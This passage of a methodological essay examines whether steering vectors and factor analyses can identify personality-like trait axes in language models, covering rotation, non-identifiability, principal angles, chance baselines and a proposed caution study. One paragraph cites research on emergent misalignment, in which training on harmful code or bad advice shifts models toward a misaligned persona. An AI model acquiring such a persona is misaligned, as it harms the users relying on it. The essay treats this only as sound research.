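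If steering one trait affects others because their directions overlap, removing the overlap should prevent this. Bhandari and colleagues therefore made the five directions exactly perpendicular. The table shows the average effect across the five traits, measured as the difference between scores under positive and negative steering, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Intended trait | Most affected other trait |
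|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original directions | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, perpendicular directions | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B, original directions | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B, perpendicular directions | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The side effects remained almost as large as the intended effects. According to the paper's abstract, the perpendicular directions can weaken steering, but on average they hardly weakened it. The main drawback was that fluency dropped for all traits compared with the team's earlier results.

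Perpendicular directions can have related effects because later layers mix them. The language model that judged the answers may also have treated open-minded answers as agreeable. Learning each direction from activations that already include the shifts for earlier traits can reduce the interference. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) used this method and improved control over several traits at once.

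Even five perfectly perpendicular directions would not identify the traits, because any rotation of them gives another five. A shared subspace doesn't identify them either. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that a low-dimensional subspace retains over 95% of the variation among the Big Five directions. Five directions cannot span more than five dimensions, so this result is informative only if the subspace has fewer than five.

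### Steering with Jung's functions

If steering could identify the right traits, steering with traits from a poor theory of personality should fail. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried steering with the eight functions in Carl Jung's theory, which are the introverted and extraverted forms of thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition. Psychologists have much less evidence for this theory than for the Big Five.

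Three small models answered a Jungian questionnaire as more than 2,100 fictional characters. For each function, the team subtracted the average activations of the ten lowest-scoring characters from those of the ten highest. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction changed the target score for every function in every model, with ranges 10 to 53 points wide on a 100-point scale. Most of the change was downward, and no score rose by more than 11 points. The ranges are somewhat inflated because the team searched many layers and strengths for the widest one.

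Zai and colleagues also made directions for pairs of functions by choosing characters with a high or low total on both. They then scaled each joint direction to length 1 and measured how much of it the best combination of the two single directions left unexplained.

| Average length left unexplained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair's own two functions | .38 | .35 | .19 |
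| Two unrelated functions | .77 | .77 | .38 |
| Random directions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is expected, because choosing characters by a total mixes the two selections. In the second row, a remainder of .77 means that two unrelated functions account for about 41% of a joint direction's squared length (1 − .77²). The eight directions evidently have much in common, perhaps a general contrast between appealing and unappealing characters.

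The paper rightly states that its results are not evidence for Jung's theory. By the same reasoning, successful steering along Big Five directions is not evidence that the Big Five are the right axes. Contrasting any two recognisable kinds of character will probably give a direction that changes questionnaire answers.

### Can outputs identify a steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs cannot show which direction represents a trait. Let h be the activations at one layer, a list of d numbers, and let o(h) be the scores, called logits, that the model gives to every possible next token. Steering adds a vector v with strength α. If the effect is small enough to be roughly linear,

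o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where the matrix J, the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each activation. Now suppose some other direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding v₀, or any nonzero multiple of it, to v changes the vector's direction but not its effect on the model's outputs. The outputs therefore cannot show which of these vectors represents the trait.

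The proof makes three mild assumptions: the network is smooth almost everywhere, the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and at least one direction affects the outputs. It also needs a direction v₀ that has no effect, which may not exist. The Jacobian J has one row per token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and only a few thousand columns, so every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede this in an appendix and argue that most directions have very small effects. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and the proof does not establish that a single v₀ has no effect for all prompts.

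Their estimate of how many directions matter does not settle the question. They found appreciable variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. But they used 200 prompts, and 200 points can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model. The estimate also shows where activations vary, not which directions affect the outputs, and they acknowledge that they have not verified that the two are linked.

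The experiments support a weaker claim. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector usually changed the scores of trait classifiers by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. But when the added vector was as long as the original, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had, so the outputs were not equivalent even though the measured trait hardly changed. The weaker result still matters for claims about traits, because a politeness classifier's scores can't be used to identify which of many vectors is the politeness direction.

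For sentiment in Llama, a contrast vector and a principal component were about 123° apart (cosine −.54) but led to similar classifier scores. This could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also give an exact argument that closely resembles the proof of rotational indeterminacy. If we multiply a layer's activations and the steering vector by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹, the two changes cancel. But this alters the network, so it creates no ambiguity for someone who studies one fixed network and can read its activations.

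### What successful steering shows

Defenders of activation directions can reply that steering is an experiment. This gives it an advantage over correlational evidence, because an experiment can rule directions out. Frising and Balcells found that the directions of greatest variance did not steer the model reliably. In *The Steerable Self*, adding activations raised the judged level of the Big Five trait by about 25% at the best layer. Directions from trained classifiers did not work reliably in the same paper, which shows that a direction can predict a trait without reliably producing it.

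A model can still have a trait when steering fails to increase it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits in two models. In one model, steering raised the score for hyperbole by 42 points but slightly lowered the score for respectfulness, probably because the model was already respectful.

Successful steering shows that a direction has an effect, but many other directions will have one too. If steering is roughly linear, the change in a trait is proportional to g · v, where v is the steering vector and g is the direction that changes the trait fastest. Every direction not perpendicular to g then has some effect, and one 45° from g has 71% of the maximum effect. This is consistent with both versions of the Assistant Axis working well.

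Rotated directions can change one trait and leave the others alone just as well as the original directions can, so this test cannot identify the true ones. Suppose steering towards helpfulness raises it by 1 and does not affect caution, steering towards caution does the reverse, and the effects add. If elaboration and reserve are the sum and difference of these two traits, divided by √2, their directions are the same combinations of the original directions. Steering towards either one then raises it by 1 and does not affect the other.

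| Direction added | Helpfulness | Caution | Elaboration | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0 | .71 | −.71 |
| Caution | 0 | 1 | .71 | .71 |
| Elaboration | .71 | .71 | 1 | 0 |
| Reserve | −.71 | .71 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher would find two directions, each perfectly specific to one trait, whether they measured only helpfulness and caution or only elaboration and reserve. Favouring one pair would require experimental evidence that distinguishes them, such as several kinds of training that all change a model's caution but not its helpfulness.

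Research on emergent misalignment comes close to such a test, and so far it does not point to a single axis. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the directions produced by training on harmful code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After the activations were rescaled to vary about equally in all directions, the cosine between the code and medical directions was only .27 to .29, so the two kinds of training had something in common but moved the model in largely different directions.

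## Which evaluation designs keep rotation choices apart from real structure?

Researchers have not singled out one set of axes by steering models, but they can still learn a good deal about traits if they claim only what their designs can support. The table lists ten designs and the strongest claim each can support, whether about covariation, dimensionality or axes.

| Design | Strongest claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Cost |
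|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report single behaviours without factors | Covariation | Any effect of rotation | Whether a behaviour belongs to something broader | Many separate results |
| Report only what every rotation leaves unchanged | Dimensionality | Conclusions that hold on one set of axes only | Which directions are traits | Almost none |
| Use several rotation criteria and many random starts | Dimensionality | Axes that depend on one formula or one starting point | Whether the items created the simple structure | Minutes of computing |
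| Fix the axes in advance and test new model families | Axes, for those items | Axes that fit one set of models by luck | Zeros that the designer built in | New families, which are scarce |
| Sample items without selecting for clean loadings | Axes, for the sampled domain | Simple structure that item selection produced | The choice of domain | Weaker, untidier factors |
| Compare factor spaces by principal angles | Dimensionality | Mistaking turned axes for different factors | Where the axes lie | The same items or the same models in both studies |
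| Compare target rotation with random data | Dimensionality | Agreement that the rotation itself creates | Whether the agreement is close enough | Minutes of computing |
| Measure the same models under several conditions | Axes | Axes whose factors do not change in proportion | Whether loadings and factor correlations stayed constant | Several times as much data |
| Train one supposed trait and measure the others | Axes | Axes that cut across the effects of training | Whether training changed only one thing | Access to weights and many training runs |
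| Compare an axis with its rotated rivals as a predictor | Axes, for those outcomes | An axis that predicts no better than its rivals | Other outcomes | Outcome data for every model |

### Doing without axes

Rotation doesn't affect results reported for single behaviours. If one model adds warnings to 40% of its answers about medicines and another to 10%, that difference doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and it may be all that a hospital choosing between them needs to know. Zhao and colleagues could have stopped at this stage, because their 79 features had passed tests of stability and of differences between models before they extracted any factors. But 79 results are hard to take in, and about four of them would correlate significantly with any given outcome by chance. The hospital also can't tell from a model's rate of warnings about medicines whether it will ask before it deletes a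 file.

Factors can summarise such behaviours without favouring any axes if the study reports only results that are the same under every rotation. If it also publishes the full table of loadings, readers can try other axes.

However, rotation can enter a study before its main analysis. Plisiecki and colleagues found a large first component in an unrotated PCA of questionnaire scores, but they had used rotation to compute some of those scores. For questionnaires with fewer items than models, they applied an oblimin rotation and used the first rotated factor, which they call "a chosen summary", as the score. If such a questionnaire had more than one factor, a different rotation would have produced different scores, and the share of variance the component explains, 47.1%, could have changed too. Repeating the PCA with unrotated first factors would show by how much.

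### Trying other rotations

An analyst can apply a dozen rotation criteria to the same factors, each from 100 random starts, and report which conclusions change. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which models benchmark scores, comes close to this. It fixes its axes with four anchor benchmarks, each meant to load on one dimension: MATH (mathematics), IFEval (instruction following), HellaSwag (common sense) and BBH (varied reasoning).

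The study checked these anchors with promax and with a rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute loadings. Both supported the four anchors, but each also suggested an alternative set. Promax replaced HellaSwag and BBH with two science benchmarks, ARC and GPQA. The other rotation kept HellaSwag but replaced IFEval and BBH with TruthfulQA and MuSR. The overall pattern of loadings stayed similar with TruthfulQA and MuSR as anchors. MATH is the only benchmark in all three sets, so the mathematics axis is probably the least arbitrary of the four.

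Agreement between rotation criteria is weaker evidence of real structure than it seems, because nearly all the criteria reward loadings near zero. If a questionnaire's designer has removed every item that loads on two factors, varimax, promax and oblimin will usually agree, and their agreement adds little to the result from any one of them. A fair comparison should include a solution that does not seek simple structure, such as the unrotated factors or Tuazon and colleagues' proposed rotation towards the meanings of questions.

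An interpretability score measures how easy a rotated solution is to read, and an easily read axis need not cause anything. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) scores many rotations of the same data on an interpretability index. Varimax missed the shortlist of best solutions both for chemical measurements of wines and for a classic set of 24 mental tests, whose factors correlate. These results are a good reason to try oblique rotations before settling for varimax.

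### Fixing the axes in advance

A stricter approach is to choose the axes before seeing new data. A confirmatory model does this by fixing more loadings at zero than are needed to determine the axes, so new data can contradict the extra zeros.

Contreras preregistered a confirmatory model of this kind, but its CFI of .528 fell short of the planned standard of fit. Contreras then switched to a model in which every item may load on every factor, and reported the change openly. This looser model can't test the choice of axes, because all its rotations fit equally well. Browne (2001) points out in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that researchers often turn confirmatory analysis into exploration in this way, by modifying a rejected model to make it fit.

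In *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996) found that confirmatory models of the Big Five fitted the answers of 229 adults poorly, although the loadings approximated the expected pattern. They recommended target rotation instead, which reproduced the five factors in Chinese and Japanese versions of the questionnaire. *A Psychometric Replication Study of the NEO-PI-R Structure* (2019) criticizes some psychologists for rejecting confirmatory tests because they did not support the Big Five.

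The complaint is fair, since nobody should drop a test because of its result. But McCrae and colleagues were right that models that fix loadings at exactly zero describe most questionnaires badly and can fail because of many small loadings that don't matter. A researcher can address both points by registering in advance a target and the level of agreement that would count as failure.

A current dispute about great ape personality shows why researchers should define a failed replication before testing for one. In *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, Weiss (2026) defends target rotation against a critic who had counted how many items load mainly on the same factor in different samples. This method assumes that each item belongs to one factor, but a tiny rotation of the axes could change which factor an item with loadings of .50 and .48 mainly loads on. Using target rotation, three studies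 of chimpanzees found that dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness matched an earlier structure at least fairly well, while neuroticism and openness did not. The researchers blamed the questionnaire and added items, which partly solved the problem. They may well have been right, but researchers could give the same explanation for any factor that fails to replicate.

A target can also include habits of answering. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* rotates its components towards an expected pattern, with one component for emotional intelligence and another for agreeing with everything.

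For language models, the new sample should come from developers that played no part in the original study. Contreras has released the 100-item questionnaire and the scoring code. Giving the questionnaire to 25 new models 30 times each would take 75,000 short requests, so finding enough independent developers would be harder than getting enough computing power.

### Sampling the items

Testing new model families cannot reveal zero loadings that the designer created by dropping items that loaded on more than one factor. Detecting those requires items selected by a rule that ignores their loadings. De Vries (2020), in *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits*, used such a rule to study how people behave when they play sports. Three raters reduced 7,918 common adjectives to 1,113, and 14 experts reduced those to the 321 that best described a way of playing. Then 555 people rated themselves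 on all 321, and nobody removed a word for loading on two factors.

The results were less tidy than those from a finished questionnaire. Six components explained only about 20% of the variance, and one of them, agility, was a physical capacity rather than a personality trait, because the instructions had not excluded words like "supple" and "fast". Representative sampling usually has this drawback, but it is still worthwhile because a factor the researcher did not plan is at least not a product of their expectations.

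Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping features that were stable and distinguished models, whatever their loadings. But their list of candidates contained many versions of the same few behaviours, which can create clusters even without selection. A better design would draw two separate samples of behaviours from one broad list, analyse each on its own and correlate the resulting scores across models. If both samples gave a caution factor that ranked the models the same way, the axis would not depend on particular items, though it could still depend on the list.

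### Principal angles

Researchers should check whether two studies found the same factor space before asking whether they found the same traits. They can do this with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until one space has no directions left. The spaces coincide if all the angles are zero and are orthogonal if all are 90°.

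To calculate the angles, let Q₁ and Q₂ have perpendicular columns of length one that span the same spaces as the loadings Λ₁ and Λ₂, and let

C = Q₁ᵀQ₂

The eigenvalues of CCᵀ are the squared cosines of the principal angles. Rotating the first study's axes by T changes CCᵀ to TᵀCCᵀT, which has the same eigenvalues, so the angles stay the same. Oblique rotation doesn't affect them either, because it leaves the space unchanged.

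Suppose three studies each find two factors in the four behaviours from the earlier example. Study 1 places its axes at helpfulness and caution, and Study 2 places them at elaboration and reserve.

| Item | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers help | .80, 0 | .57, −.57 | .12, .28 |
| Explains at length | .57, .57 | .80, 0 | .68, .28 |
| Adds warnings | 0, .80 | .57, .57 | −.28, .12 |
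| Withholds unasked opinions | −.57, .57 | 0, .80 | −.28, .68 |

The first factor of Study 1 has a congruence of .71 with the first factors of Study 2 and Study 3, and the second factors also have a congruence of .71 in both comparisons. Someone who compared only the axes would report the same weak match for both studies.

The loading columns within each study are perpendicular, so C is simply the table of congruences between the factors of two studies.

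| | C | CCᵀ | Principal angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies 1 and 2 | (.71, −.71), (.71, .71) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0° and 0° |
| Studies 1 and 3 | (.71, 0), (0, .71) | (.5, 0), (0, .5) | 45° and 45° |

Studies 1 and 2 found the same space and differ only in where they placed the axes. Target rotation would raise their congruences to 1.00. Study 3 found a different space, and no rotation can bring any of its factors closer than 45° to the space of Study 1.

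The angles should also be compared with a chance baseline. For two unrelated spaces of m dimensions in p items, the squared cosines average m/p. With two factors and four items, that average is .5, so the 45° between Studies 1 and 3 is about what chance would produce. With five factors and 240 items, the average is .02, or an angle of about 82°, so two spaces 45° apart would have a good deal in common.

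If two studies gave different items to the same models, researchers can compare factor scores instead of loadings. The cosines are then called canonical correlations. This method would suit the data from Contreras and from Plisiecki and colleagues, although the two studies share few models. With 15 shared models, five unrelated factors would explain on average 36% (5/14) of the variance in Plisiecki and colleagues' first component by chance, so only a very close match would be good evidence of shared structure.

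### How much agreement does target rotation create?

Horn's warning that target rotation can find agreement even in random data applies to the method that McCrae and colleagues recommend as well. If two unrelated studies each have m uncorrelated factors and p items, with p much larger than m, their average congruence after the best orthogonal rotation is roughly

.85 √(m/p)

For five factors, this is .35 with 30 items, .19 with 100 and .12 with 240. Individual factors can reach much higher values, so a researcher needs the whole distribution, not just its average.

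Many studies use a fixed cutoff instead. De Vries split the 555 respondents into random halves 500 times, rotated one half's components towards the other's and required an average congruence of at least .75. A simulation study had estimated the highest congruence expected by chance at about .73, and an analysis with 1,000 random comparisons had estimated it at about .75. Five of the six components passed, with values from .80 to .94. The sixth, inventiveness, reached only .68, but De Vries kept it because it was easy to interpret and resembled openness to experience.

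The cutoff was too strict as a test of chance here. With 321 words and six components, unrelated loadings would have an average congruence of about .12, so .68 is far above chance, even if it falls well short of a precise replication. With ten items and five factors, the chance average would be about .6, and .75 would be unimpressive. *Majestic tigers*, a study of personality in Amur tigers, found congruences of .89, .76 and .64 for three factors in a second sample. Whether .64 is better than chance depends on the number of items.

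Random numbers are too weak a baseline when the real loadings are all positive, because any two all-positive columns match fairly well. For a better baseline, the analyst can keep the real loadings, shuffle the item labels in one study and redo the rotation, repeating the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times. If the number of factors and the choice of items also came from the data, the analyst should instead shuffle the original answers within each column and rerun the whole analysis each time.

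None of this is difficult or new. In *An Application of Inferential Statistics to the Factorial Invariance Problem*, Skakun, Maguire and Hakstian (1976) simulated a baseline for the squared differences that remain after rotation. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* gives code for the rotation, using samples from New Zealand and Brazil. The shuffling needs only a few more lines of code.

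However, congruence above chance doesn't show that two factors are the same. Lovik and colleagues cite work in which factors known to differ passed significance tests for congruence. A study should therefore report the congruence, the 95th percentile of the shuffled values, and a separate, higher threshold for calling two factors the same.

### Conditions, training and prediction

Measuring the same models under several prompts can identify the axes if the prompts change the factors' variances in different proportions. If the models are independent and their scores correlate .8 between two prompts, detecting this difference with 60 models requires one factor's variance to change about 1.5 times as much as another's. With 25 models, it has to change about twice as much.

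Zhao and colleagues have runs from 12 types of task, which could serve as conditions. They removed the average effect of each task and then pooled the runs. This was sensible for their purpose, but it discards any change in variance from task to task. The tasks could still be analyzed separately, though the data would have gaps because a model needed runs in only two types of task to enter the study.

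Training experiments are most informative when they include behaviours on which rival axes disagree. In the four-item example, training that changes only caution should leave "volunteers help" unchanged, and training that changes only elaboration should leave "withholds unasked opinions" unchanged. A single training run is not enough, because its designer may have chosen it to change behaviour along the named axis. If rewards, imitation of careful answers and training in several subjects all left "volunteers help" unchanged, that would be evidence for the caution axis. The experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues and by Domingues and colleagues measured how far the effects of training spread, but did not test which of several rotated axes described those effects best.

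The easiest way to compare rival axes is to test how well they predict an outcome, because many studies have already measured one. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, task success correlates .38 with planful and .06 with deliberate. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the axis that best predicts success lies only 9° from planful (tan 9° ≈ .06/.38) and predicts barely better. This mildly supports the planful axis, but with 78 models, the best axis could lie about 33° further in either direction because of sampling error. The axis that best predicts a model's release date lies 30° from planful, on the opposite side from the success axis.

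For any outcome that the factors predict, some axis predicts it best, so one outcome can't show that an axis is a trait. The evidence would be much stronger if the best axes for many outcomes lay along the same few directions, particularly if people with no stake in those directions had chosen the outcomes.

### A test of the claim that models differ in caution

A researcher can show that some models warn or refuse more often than others without using factors. The following design could test the stronger claim that caution is a trait, meaning that one direction accounts for warnings, refusals and checks across many subjects better than rival directions do.

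| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Rows | 60 models from 20 developers, three from each |
| Items | 120 rates of behaviour: ten behaviours in each of 12 subjects |
| Conditions | Four system prompts |
| Held-out families | The 18 models of six developers |
| Behavioural criterion | Human ratings of caution, and whether an agent asks before an irreversible step |
| Training | Five open-weight models, each trained for caution in three different ways |

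Limiting each developer to three models keeps the models in the sample reasonably independent. If models from one developer correlate .5 on each item, 60 models give correlation estimates about as precise as 40 independent models would.

The items should be observed behaviours, since a model's self-reported caution is weak evidence of how cautiously it acts. The researcher draws requests at random from logs of real use and records how often each model warns, declines, asks for confirmation or checks a fact. The items should also cover behaviours relevant to the rival axes, such as explaining at length, volunteering help and withholding opinions. The researcher keeps every item that reliably distinguishes models, whatever its loadings.

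One prompt could give no instructions, another could say that mistakes would have serious consequences, a third could ask for short answers and a fourth could ask for frank opinions. A pilot with a few models should confirm that the prompts change how much the models differ.

The researcher first analyses the 42 models from 14 developers to settle the number of factors, compare several rotations and produce target loadings for caution, elaboration and reserve. The researcher then registers these targets and the thresholds for failure before looking at the other six developers' models.

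In Contreras's study, a median of 37 human ratings per model gave a reliability of .62 for caution. About 90 ratings per model would raise it to .80, or 5,400 ratings for 60 models. Contreras paid raters $2.50 for a session of six ratings, so the total would be about $2,250 before fees. The number of models is a harder limit than the cost. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 takes about 50 models, and with 18 held-out models the researcher could reliably detect only correlations of about .6 or more. The researcher should therefore also leave out each of the 20 developers in turn and predict its models' ratings from axes fitted to the rest, so that the test uses all 60 models.

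The claim fails if the held-out loadings match the target no better than shuffled loadings do, because the models then have no common caution dimension to name. A less obvious failure seems more likely, in which the factor space replicates with small principal angles, but elaboration predicts the human ratings as well as caution does, and training for caution changes "volunteers help" as much as it changes "withholds unasked opinions". In that case, the researcher should report a space of related behaviours and stop calling caution a trait. The claim would pass a demanding test if the prompts, the training and the ratings all supported the registered caution axis over its rivals.

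### Which steps have researchers taken?

Published studies have tried many parts of this design, but on different models and for different purposes.

| Step | What researchers have done with language models | What the main trait and value studies still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Single behaviours | Zhao and colleagues tested 318 features one by one | Little |
| Several rotations | *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* compared two rotations of benchmark scores | The same comparison for traits and values |
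| New families | Contreras left out each developer in turn, then rotated the factors to match | Axes fixed in advance and tested on new developers |
| Unselected items | Zhao and colleagues ignored loadings when choosing features | Two independent samples of items |
| Principal angles | No example in the main studies | A comparison of any two factor spaces |
| Chance baseline | Han, Lim and colleagues compared rotated value directions with random ones | A shuffled baseline for personality factors after target rotation |
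| Several conditions | Plisiecki and colleagues had models answer as themselves and as a typical human | Use of the conditions to locate the axes |
| Training | Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour and measured its spread | A comparison with rotated axes |
| Rival predictors | Zhao and colleagues related each factor to task success | A test of rotated axes on held-out models |

Some of the missing steps need no new data. Anyone could try other rotations and add shuffled baselines using the answers released by Contreras and by Plisiecki and colleagues. Testing models from new developers and repeating training runs are more expensive, but those are the steps that could show whether an axis is named correctly.
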